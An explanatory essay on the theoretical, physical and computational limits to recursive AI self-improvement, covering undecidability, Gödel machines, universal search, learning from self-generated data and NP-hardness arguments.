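# Physical and computational limits on how fast AI can improve itself

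## What is being limited, and what makes a limit firm?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far outdoes every human at every intellectual task. He argued that because designing machines is one of those tasks, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind.

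Parts of that loop already run. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and describes language models that revise their own answers, train on data they generated and rewrite the software around them. It also cites Anthropic's claim that, as of May 2026, its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, though people there still chose which research problems to pursue. Nearly all the surveyed papers concern bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test such as a proof checker. Far fewer study systems that also rewrite the test. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and from gains that explode to gains that quickly fizzle out. That broad definition suits a study of limits because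 a limit might keep gains from exploding.

Good's argument allows for this. Even if a machine can build a better one, the improvement could be small or take a long time. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) points to a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers made explicit, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. That premise could fail for mathematical, physical or manufacturing reasons.

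### Three loops and a common unit

AI can improve AI through hardware as well as software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data behind the next AI. For example, a model might find a training method that reaches the same ability with less computation, which the lab then uses to train the model's successor. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips, for example by taking over the research work at Nvidia, which designs AI chips, or at ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI increases the quantity of chips, with robots building and running more factories and even mining the raw materials.

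The loops run at very different speeds. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new frontier model takes about three months, getting new chip technology into factories and producing a decent stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. A limit on one loop need not stop the others. If software reaches its limit, better chips can still increase the amount of computation, and new hardware probably allows some further software gains.

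Comparing gains across the loops takes a common unit. AI researchers count computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers. They usually quote large gains in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten, so that a thousandfold gain is three orders of magnitude. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a lab spends 10²⁶ FLOP on an algorithm ten times as efficient as last year's, its effective compute in last year's terms is 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues put recent growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year, from 4.2 times as much physical computation and a threefold gain in algorithms. (The product is nearer thirteen than ten. These are rough figures.)

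Davidson and colleagues estimate gains in intelligence from gains in effective compute by noting that each thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced a jump in capability about as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. This extrapolates from a handful of jumps. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would produce a system good at everything, because much recent progress came from training on problems with checkable answers, and performance may plateau where answers can't be checked.

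Limits on intelligence itself are hard to set, partly because its growth can look very different depending on the scale used to measure it. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a chess program whose score at time *t* is simply *t*, with perfect play scored as 1. On this scale, the program improves steadily until it reaches 1. If the same play is rescored as 1/(1 − *t*), the score reaches 10 at *t* = 0.9 and 1,000 at *t* = 0.999, and goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but the example is a reason not to read much into the shape of any curve labelled "intelligence". Seconds, joules and FLOP per joule (the number of operations a chip performs for one joule of energy) do not have this problem, and most of the limits that anyone can state precisely are limits on quantities like these.

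### Level limits and rate limits

A level limit is a bound on how capable or efficient a system can ever become. It doesn't determine how long reaching that level takes. For example, suppose a process can improve AI at most a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings. That would take about a month at one doubling every three days, or a century at one every ten years. A rate limit is a bound on how fast capability or efficiency can grow, and it doesn't determine where the growth ends.

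Ord works out how each kind of limit changes the curve of capability over time. A level limit flattens it. A cap on the absolute gain per year bends it towards a straight line, and a cap on percentage growth bends it towards an exponential. Starting from 1, a process that can add at most 1 a year needs at least 999 years to reach 1,000, whereas one that can at most double each year needs about ten. Ord considers a minimum generation time, meaning a minimum time for one round of improvement, a particularly likely source of rate limits.

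A level limit can stay out of sight for most of the climb. The simplest model with a ceiling is the logistic equation,

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

where A is capability, k the growth rate without any ceiling, and K the ceiling. Take K = 1,000. When A is 10, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling at all. When A is 500, it is half as fast. So a long run of smooth exponential progress is rather weak evidence that no ceiling exists.

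There may also be several limits, each lower than the last. Ord's list starts with the limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could still lose an unbalanced game. The list continues down through the limits of intelligence for a given stock of matter and energy, of the best possible silicon chip, of the best possible neural network and of the available training data. Self-improvement might also stall below all of these because of some defect in the AI that began it.

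A level limit can also arise without an external barrier, because a system can keep improving forever and still never pass a fixed level. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) describes a system whose every gain is half the size of the last. If it starts at 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, it never gets past 200.

The two kinds of limit interact. Davidson and colleagues observe that a higher ceiling gives progress more time to accelerate, and so allows a higher top speed. Underestimating the ceiling of an accelerating process therefore leads to underestimating its top speed. Suppose, for example, that the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With room for only ten doublings, the last takes between four and five months, but with room for forty (about twelve orders of magnitude), the last takes about six days.

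### Five grades of firmness

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) models the resources behind AI growth with a set of constraints: a minimum energy for erasing a bit, maximum rates for moving data, and a ceiling on computation that depends on how quickly firms can fabricate and deploy chips. Written as inequalities, these look much alike. But no engineer will ever lower the minimum energy for erasing a bit at a given temperature, while another factory would shift the ceiling on computation. It is worth grading limits by what it would take to remove them:

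1. Theorem. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide correctly, for every program it might receive, whether that program has some given non-trivial behaviour.
2. Well-tested physical law. No signal travels faster than light, so a message between two chips 30 metres apart takes at least a tenth of a microsecond. (The Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit releases, is of this grade too.)
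3. Unproved conjecture with strong support. Most experts believe that no fast general method exists for NP-hard problems, those at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.
4. Limit of present technology. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips have about two orders of magnitude of improvement left within the current paradigm, against about six if a new technology could approach the Landauer limit.
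5. Limit of money, organisation or regulation. A law that made companies pause at a set level of capability, one of the restrictions Ord mentions, would hold for as long as the legislature kept it in force.

Only theorems and well-tested physical laws set strictly firm limits, meaning limits that no better design can remove. A conjecture could turn out to be false, although nobody should plan on it. Redesign can move the limits of present technology. Money or a political decision can move the limits at the bottom of the list, though not necessarily quickly.

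A firm limit applies only where its premises hold. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem as an obstacle to a system that searches blindly through the space of programs and must test whatever it finds, but he grants that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem. Similarly, the Landauer limit applies to computation that erases information, and Davidson and colleagues note that reversible computing, which avoids the erasure, could conceivably go beyond it. Whether self-improving AI meets the conditions of a given theorem or law is therefore a separate question, and often the harder one.

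A firm limit can also be very distant. Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out infinite progress in finite time. Engineering difficulties are the weakest grade of limit, but he thinks they may well stop the process long before physics does.

### Does a limit lie near enough to matter?

Yampolskiy, Walsh and Hutter have all argued from limits of this kind, but they reach different conclusions. Yampolskiy collects obstacles to self-improving software, including the physical limits of computation, unsolvable problems, and problems that can only be solved approximately if the standard conjectures about complexity are true. Walsh cites physical and computational limits among his arguments against runaway exponential growth. He did not doubt that superhuman machines would come, and in 2016 he expected them within thirty or forty years. Hutter asks whether intelligence has a maximum. It does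 under one formal definition, which averages an agent's performance over all the environments it might face, and a theoretical agent named AIXI reaches that maximum. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems could only approach its score.

The usual reply is that a limit matters only if it is close to where we are now. Yampolskiy concedes that present systems are probably very far from the upper bounds, so a process that eventually stops could still look like superintelligence to us. Hutter similarly argues that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that even a bounded intelligence explosion could transform the world. Davidson and colleagues estimate that there is room for growth of about 12 orders of magnitude from software, 6 from chip technology and 5 from chip production using energy captured on Earth. The total of 23 would allow about 23 years of growth at the recent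 rate of tenfold a year. They stress that the numbers are very rough, and the summary of the same work gives 13 for software.

This reply seems right for the physical ceilings on computation, but it is weaker for intelligence itself, because nobody knows how close humans are to any limit. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to a limit, and no more reason to suppose that any limit is far beyond it. Hutter doubts that humans are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, but says he cannot rule it out. He extrapolates from the fact that dogs are more intelligent than worms and humans more intelligent than dogs, and sees nothing to suggest that the series ends with us. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much further the series runs, or how useful the extra intelligence would be for designing chips and training methods.

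The reply does not apply to rate limits. If training a successor takes three months, it takes three months whether the ceiling is two orders of magnitude away or twenty. Distance is also irrelevant to undecidable problems, the yes-or-no questions that no program can answer correctly for every input. As Walsh notes, no growth in performance makes an undecidable problem decidable, so a system with a trillion times today's computation would be no closer to a general solution. Such problems matter here only if a program has to solve one to improve itself.

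## Do undecidable problems stop a program from improving itself?

Undecidable problems don't stop a program from improving itself, because in practice it only has to find some changes that it can check. They would stop it if it needed a general method for telling good rewrites from bad ones, since no such method can exist. Most of the disagreement in the literature is about how much a program can improve by relying only on changes it can check.

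### Why no program can judge every rewrite

The standard undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. The argument that no program can do this in every case goes back to a 1936 paper by Alan Turing. Suppose someone had written such a program, H. They could then write another program, D, which takes a program as input and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own code. D runs for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

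The same argument applies to self-improvement. Suppose a system has a possible successor B that is better, and suppose a program J could decide, for every rewrite of the system, whether it is an improvement. For any program p and input x, we can construct a rewrite R that runs p on x, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like B. If p stops on x, R does everything B does and is an improvement. If p never stops, R never produces any output and is useless. J could therefore determine whether p stops on x by checking whether R is an improvement. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so J cannot exist.

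Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of input–output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applies the theorem to self-improving AI and concludes that any judge that always gives an answer must either approve some rewrites that are not improvements or reject some that are. The theorem still allows a cautious judge that rejects whatever it cannot verify. Such a judge never approves a bad rewrite, but it misses some good ones.

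The theorem also assumes that a program's value depends only on what it computes, not on how long it takes. An answer after a billion years is then as good as an answer now, so the judge has to distinguish a very slow program from one that never finishes. People building AI don't have to do this, because they can decide whether a rewrite scores higher on a fixed set of test questions by running it up to a time limit.

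### No way to know when to stop

Undecidability also affects the end of the self-improvement process. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. No program can compute this length for every input. If one could, a program perhaps a few thousand bits long could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This is a contradiction, because no program shorter than a million bits can print that string.

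Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, conjectures that if intelligence has an upper limit, self-improving systems will reach it and then shrink their code down to the smallest program with that level of intelligence. A system might well find that program, but it would have no general way to confirm that no smaller one existed. It could still adopt every shorter version it found.

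In contrast to the results above, improvements in speed may have no limit. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some computable problems have no fastest program. In one version of the theorem, for any program that takes T(n) steps on input n, another program solves the same problem in at most log₂ T(n) steps on all but finitely many inputs. On those inputs, a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps shrinks to at most 100, and a further program can shorten it again. However, Blum constructed these problems to prove the theorem, and nobody has shown that any problem in AI development resembles them. The theorem also guarantees that a faster program exists but gives no general method for finding it.

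### Rewriting only after a proof

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an extreme version of the cautious judge. A Gödel machine changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. It starts with two programs. One interacts with the world and may be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the resources each computation uses, the environment (as far as it is known), the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the machine's initial code. Another axiom states the utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

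The proof searcher looks for a candidate rewrite together with a proof that

u(switch now) > u(keep searching),

where u is the utility. Once it has both, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side is the clever part. To keep searching is to keep open the option of every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so a proof of the inequality has already taken those into account. From this Schmidhuber derives that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms (which must be consistent) and its initial proof searcher. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility, only to show which is larger. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines will repay the moment it takes to install the change.

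Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must pass over any improvement whose value it cannot prove, however large. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms of this kind leaves some true statements unprovable, and some proofs that do exist need more time or memory than the machine has. In response to Rice's theorem, he argues that it concerns functions over infinitely many inputs, whereas a machine with a finite life deals with a limited number of events.

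The axioms look like the bigger problem. They would have to describe how a change to a training method affects the resulting network's abilities, precisely enough to support proofs, and no existing theory of deep learning comes close to that. A Gödel machine in charge of a modern AI system would probably find almost no changes it could prove worthwhile, so it would make almost none. Zhang and colleagues report that practical systems inspired by the idea use statistical tests instead of proofs.

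Requiring proof creates another difficulty when the successor also acts on proofs, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a system acts only on what it can prove from a set of axioms T, and is designing a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. To approve the successor in advance, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only if T can already prove X. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that implication for every X, because it would then prove every statement, including the false ones. The parent would have to work through each of the successor's decisions itself, which would leave little point in having a successor.

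A parent program can verify a successor that uses weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But each generation then has weaker axioms than the one before, so a chain that starts with a finite number of levels of strength eventually ends.

It is less clear how much this limits the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber argues that a proof of the inequality also covers all later self-changes, so the machine needs no separate proof that it can trust them. It is hard to see how this could work for a rewrite that helps only through later proofs, since the machine would have to assume that those proofs are correct. Zhang and colleagues mention probabilistic forms of self-trust that partly avoid Löb's theorem, but their own model settles for approximate trust over a limited period. AI companies do roughly the same, since none of them proves a model sound before letting it write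 code for the next one.

### Running every program instead

A system can run all possible programs instead of proving anything about them. Leonid Levin's universal search does this for problems whose answers are quick to check. It runs each program in turn for a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of program length, then checks any output. It doesn't need to work out whether a program halts, because it stops each one when its time is up.

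If some program w solves problems of difficulty k in f(k) steps, universal search takes at most on the order of f(k)/P(w) steps, where P(w) is w's share of the time. Since P(w) doesn't depend on k, universal search is as fast as the best program, up to a constant factor. For problems of this kind, that also rules out Blum's endless speedups, apart from constant factors and the time spent on checking.

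The constant makes the method useless. A program of 1,000 bits gets a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ share of the running time, so the search is about 10³⁰¹ times slower than the program it is looking for. Schmidhuber puts the typical slowdown at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and a program of about 415 bytes is enough to reach 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Faster hardware hardly helps, because each extra bit of program length doubles the time. Davidson and colleagues estimate 11 orders of magnitude of growth from chip technology and chip production, which would extend the search to programs about 37 bits longer, or fewer than five characters of code.

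Hutter's version works for any well-defined problem. It goes through all proofs in order of length, looking for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit, and meanwhile runs the one with the best limit so far. It can come within, say, 1% of the speed of the fastest such program, plus a delay that does not depend on the input. But the delay includes the search for the proof, which takes time exponential in the proof's length.

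So computer scientists have had an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant since the 1970s, and in practice self-improvement on such problems could only reduce that constant. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine partly to do this. Unlike universal search, which can never change its own method, a Gödel machine can replace its proof searcher once it has proved that switching to a faster one is worthwhile. However, it finds its first proof by universal search, so the constant still slows it down at least once. Yampolskiy classes both as brute force, and contrasts them with a system competent enough at science to engineer a replacement and test it.

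### What can a closed system gain?

Other arguments against self-improvement are based on how much information a program can gain. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney considered a program that outputs an improved version of itself, which does the same in turn, and so on. Yampolskiy reports that Mahoney proved that the Kolmogorov complexity of the nth version grows no faster than log n. Anyone who has the first program can recover the nth by running the chain, so a complete description of the nth needs only the first program and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. After a million generations, the program contains only about 20 bits of information that the original lacked.

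This holds only if the program receives no outside input, such as thermometer readings or even coin flips. More importantly, Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so anything a program could eventually work out counts as already present in it. By this measure, a program that contains the rules of chess already contains perfect play, because a short program could search the whole game given enough time. A system that started with the rules and a few lines of learning code and learned to play at grandmaster level would have gained almost nothing in Mahoney's sense.

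Yampolskiy sketches a related proof that a program cannot modify itself to solve a problem that it could not solve before. Any change it makes could count as part of its solution, so it must already have been able to solve the problem. The sketch does not distinguish between what a program could do eventually and what it can do in an hour, and the latter is what matters for self-improvement.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue from training rather than from code. Suppose a language model with output distribution Q generates text, and a successor with distribution R learns to predict that text. The successor's average loss is

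H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of the text, which the successor cannot change, and D(Q‖R) measures how far R departs from Q. D is zero when R equals Q and positive otherwise, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. With limited samples, even the copy degrades. In the simplest case, each generation takes its frequencies from N samples of the previous one, and diversity (the chance that two random outputs differ) falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. At 1,000 samples, half of it has gone after about 690 generations.

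The premise is that the successor only imitates, and that nothing else picks out the better outputs. Zenil and colleagues claim no more than this, and they correct an earlier claim that every generation needs a minimum fixed share of outside data. In a simple model where each generation mixes its predecessor's distribution with the true one, giving the true distribution a share of 1/(t + 2) at generation t is enough to remove the initial error in the long run, even though that share shrinks toward zero. If the share is 1/(t + 2)², half of the initial error never goes away.

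A system can generate its own training data without being closed. Self-play in chess or Go works because the rules determine who won. A theorem prover can write its own conjectures and proofs as long as a sound checker rejects invalid proofs, and a program that rewrites code can use measured running time as its score.

Experiments and proof checkers escape the information arguments in different ways. An experiment brings in facts that the system could not have computed, so neither argument applies. A proof checker adds no such facts, because its verdicts follow from axioms the system already had, and Mahoney's bound still holds for the prover and checker together. But a model can get better at proving theorems by training on the proofs that pass, because finding a proof takes a lot of computation and training preserves some of the result. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list in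 which one position is marked. The list fully determines where the mark is, but if it has 1,024 positions and a learner can inspect only half of them, the learner gets on average 5.5 of the 10 bits needed to locate the mark. It can get the rest by inspecting the other positions, which takes more computation but no new data.

A compiler is a mixed case. The system could have worked out for itself whether a program compiles, but it has to measure how fast the program runs on a real chip. An outside measurement doesn't guarantee that the gains continue. Yampolskiy describes an optimising compiler applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%. After a few more passes there is nothing left to gain, however often the compiler's speed is measured, because it has a fixed set of optimisations.

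Experimental results fit Zenil and colleagues' argument fairly well. Chen and colleagues find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger when the check behind it is stronger, with formal proof checkers the strongest checks and models' assessments of themselves the weakest. They describe a study of literary translation with nine language models and seven language pairs, in which revision improved fluency and style much more consistently than faithfulness to the original. Revision moved the drafts towards what the revising model would have written anyway, which is close to what the formula for a model learning from itself predicts.

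Zenil and colleagues think the hard case is improving the test that measures success. In chess that measure never changes, but a system meant to get better at everything would eventually have to improve its own standards too, and could then mistake agreement with itself for progress. They think it would need to build explicit models, such as programs or equations, and check their consequences against evidence. They grant that some frontier systems already do part of this.

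### Testing one change at a time

The main reply to the undecidability arguments is that a system needs to evaluate only the rewrites it is considering, not every possible one, and it can discard any it cannot evaluate. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, makes a similar point in answer to Walsh, arguing that a system can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues build the reply into their formal model by stopping each test after a fixed number of steps, which makes the result computable.

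A test with a time limit misses effects that only appear later, and it sometimes approves a change that passed by luck. Yampolskiy adds that most changes help in some areas and hurt in others, so someone has to decide how to weigh better chess against worse poker. He also notes that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own. These problems are serious, but they have little to do with undecidability. Human programmers face most of them too, and they can still fix bugs despite Rice's theorem.

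The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, is roughly a Gödel machine that uses tests instead of proofs. It starts with a single coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it propose a change to its own code based on its past failures, and tests the altered agent on a benchmark of programming tasks. Agents that still work go into the archive even if they score poorly, because a poor agent sometimes leads to a good one. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages.

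A machine that required proof would probably not have made any of these changes, so the result is good evidence that undecidability doesn't prevent self-improvement. But the agents improved the software around a language model that stayed the same, as did the benchmark and the rules for running the archive. The result is therefore rather weak evidence that such improvement can go on for long.

Zhang and colleagues describe two later systems that change how agents are chosen or scored. An agent's own score may be a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be, so the Huxley Gödel Machine estimates the long-term prospects of the agent's whole line of descent. The Red Queen Gödel Machine comes nearest to the hard case of a system that improves its own test. It lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, within limited periods that keep the target reasonably stable.

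### A threshold for introspection

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improving AI faces another kind of barrier, a threshold similar to one John von Neumann proposed for machines that build other machines. In the late 1940s, he suggested that machines below some critical size can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines as complex or more so. Zhang and colleagues think a system can keep improving without outside help only if it has a usable description of itself and can simulate its own behaviour. They offer no scale for measuring how far a given system is from the threshold.

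A program can contain a complete description of itself and still have room to produce output. Yampolskiy objects that a complete self-model would take up all of a system's memory, but short programs can print their own source code by storing a template and filling it in with the template itself. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that programs can also perform any computable operation on their own code. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version. They prove that such a program can turn into any other program through a series of self-modifications. However, the proof works by counting through all possible strings in order, so the number of steps can grow exponentially with the length of the change, as it does in universal search. Reaching one particular 1,000-bit change could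 take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a converse, that a finite system must contain a description of itself if it can make every possible edit to itself, works out each edit on its own, and gets its code from nobody else. They find no evidence that current language models meet this standard, because a deployed model has no established way to read or control its own weights, which are far too large to fit into the text it can take in at once.

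That seems right for a language model running alone, but AI companies don't improve AI that way. The code and the weights are files, and an agent with the right permissions can copy them, edit them or start a new training run, so the premise that nobody supplies the system with its own code is false in this case. Zhang and colleagues recognise this exception and count such a system as dependent on outside support. That label may be right, but the improvement is just as large. A system also doesn't need to be able to make every possible edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores without changing the weights, and human researchers keep training better models while understanding very little of what the weights of the old ones mean.

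## Does NP-hardness make each improvement harder to find?

A system that can test any change to itself still has to find changes worth testing. NP-hardness probably rules out a fast method that always finds the best chip layout, schedule or neural network weights. But a system can keep improving without finding the best design, so NP-hardness doesn't imply that each improvement is harder to find than the last.

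### What is proven and what is conjectured

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with n, the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. One example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Checking one combination is easy, but a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ combinations.

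A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm can translate every problem in NP into it, so a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Problems that are both NP-hard and in NP are NP-complete. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete. 3-SAT, a restricted version in which the formula is a list of clauses with three terms each, is also NP-complete.

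These results are theorems, and so are some statements about exponential difficulty. For example, deciding who wins from a given position in chess, generalised to an n × n board, provably takes exponential time. But showing that no NP-hard problem has a fast solution would require proving that P and NP are different, and nobody has done that. In a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88% of respondents believed that P and NP are different.

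The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It holds that for some number c greater than 1, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in fewer than cⁿ steps. The best published methods take about 1.31ⁿ steps. If P ≠ NP but the hypothesis is false, a method could still take, say, 2^√n steps. At 10,000 variables that would be about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10¹¹⁷³ for 1.31ⁿ.

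According to Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough*, OpenAI has claimed a method for 3-SAT that would refute the hypothesis, and Impagliazzo and Paturi are reviewing it with Ryan Williams of MIT. The newsletter relies on an explanation by Anthropic's Claude, so the details are second-hand. The method would not settle whether P = NP, but Williams reportedly thinks it should make computer scientists take that possibility more seriously.

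Another recent result makes hardness look more likely. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs in November 2026 of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart to P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. Three independent programs have checked Anthropic's proof, but there is no public record that mathematicians have fully reviewed it. The result doesn't imply P ≠ NP, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

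### Why AI development meets NP-hard problems

Many routine tasks in building AI are NP-hard in their general form, including placing the components of a circuit to keep the wires short, scheduling jobs across processors to finish as early as possible, and deciding which variables a program should keep in a chip's few fast registers. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights makes a neural network with only three neurons classify a given set of examples correctly. In their network, two neurons feed the third, and each neuron outputs one of two values.

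The search for a better AI has the same form. The question is whether some program of at most n bits scores at least s on a given test within a time limit. This question is in NP, because anyone who has such a program can run it and check its score. It is also NP-hard in general, because the test could be whether the program prints a solution to a SAT problem. If P = NP and the fast algorithm were practical, a system could find a better program whenever one of reasonable size existed, and self-improvement might be very easy. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can do this for every test.

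AI developers don't need a method that works for every test. They have trained networks with hundreds of billions of weights despite Blum and Rivest's theorem. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and stop when the result is good enough. They can also add neurons, which usually makes a good fit easier to find. They may not want a perfect fit to the training examples, because it could reproduce the errors in them.

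NP-hardness describes how a problem's difficulty grows with its input size, n. It implies that each generation's improvements are harder to find only if we also assume that each generation has to solve larger or more difficult cases than the one before.

### Naam's argument

The novelist and technology writer Ramez Naam made an assumption of this kind in 2014. An updated version of his post, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, starts from chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet exact calculations remain impractical for systems with more than a few electrons. Even for the fastest approximate methods, the number of steps grows as N², where N is the size of the system. By analogy, Naam supposes that designing intelligence is also an N² problem.

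Suppose that designing a system of level I costs I² units of work, and that the work a designer can do in one round is proportional to its own level. A team of level 1 has built a system of level 2, so the team did 2² = 4 units of work. A designer of level I can therefore do 4I units, which gives

I(next)² = 4I, or I(next) = 2√I.

The level 2 system builds one of level 2.83, a gain of 41%. That system builds one of level 3.36, a gain of 19%, and the next reaches 3.67, a gain of 9%. The levels converge to 4, where a system can only design its equal. Naam likewise finds that the AI's intelligence doubles in total and then stops rising.

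But this calculation makes every system start from scratch and pay again for everything its predecessor had already worked out. AI developers keep their code, data and methods. If a designer has to pay only for the difference between the old design and the new one, then

I(next)² − I² = 4I.

The levels are now 2, 3.46, 5.09, 6.80 and 8.57, and the gain per round approaches 2. Each further level takes more work than the last, but the designer's capacity for work rises in the same proportion, so growth is close to linear and has no upper limit.

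Other costs give other curves. If a design costs I³, the level grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, which is slow but never stops. If it costs I¹·¹, the level grows roughly as the tenth power of the number of rounds, which would look explosive for a long time. Naam is right that, with a fixed amount of computation, any power above 1 prevents sustained exponential growth. The ceiling, however, comes from starting over. Yampolskiy makes a related point with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, whose terms keep shrinking although the total grows without limit. (It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, so growth without limit can still be useless.)

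The essayist Gwern objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that computation need not stay fixed either. Suppose the work a designer does is its level multiplied by its computation, and computation doubles each round after the first. Then the level doubles each round, from 2 to 4 to 8, even if every system starts from scratch. The growth rate then depends on how quickly the system can get more computation.

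Naam originally wrote that an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. A critic replied that the successor should be 40% smarter than the AI, and Naam's updated post gives that figure. Both figures come from √2, which is about 1.41, but they depend on different assumptions about what the human team can build. If a team of level 1 can design only a system of level 1, the rule is I(next) = √I, and an AI of level 2 designs one of level 1.41, which is 71% of its own level. But under that rule, the team could not have built the AI of level 2. If a team of level 1 can build an AI of level 2, the rule becomes I(next) = 2√I, and the successor has level 2.83, which is 41% above 2. Gwern adds that the successor never has to be worse, because an AI can copy itself.

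The larger problem is that nothing in complexity theory implies the I². A theorem about 3-SAT relates running time to the number of variables, and no established rule converts a number of variables into a level of intelligence. Naam presents the N² scaling as an analogy, and it should be treated only as one.

### From hard problems to weak AI

Gwern reconstructs the wider argument, which concerns what an AI could achieve as well as how fast it could improve, in eight steps:

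1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces, such as planning routes, proving theorems, playing Go and training neural networks, are NP-hard or harder.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than other agents.
4. Solving a slightly larger case brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
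6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, all of them together will too.
8. AIs that become intelligent agents will therefore change little in the long run.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers each of the first five doubtful or false. The trouble with the first two is that NP-hardness concerns exact methods that work for every case, including the worst. For example, the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Yet researchers have found a provably shortest route through 85,900 cities, in a case from chip manufacturing. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, far too many to try one by one, so the solver used the structure of the problem to rule out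 huge groups of routes at once.

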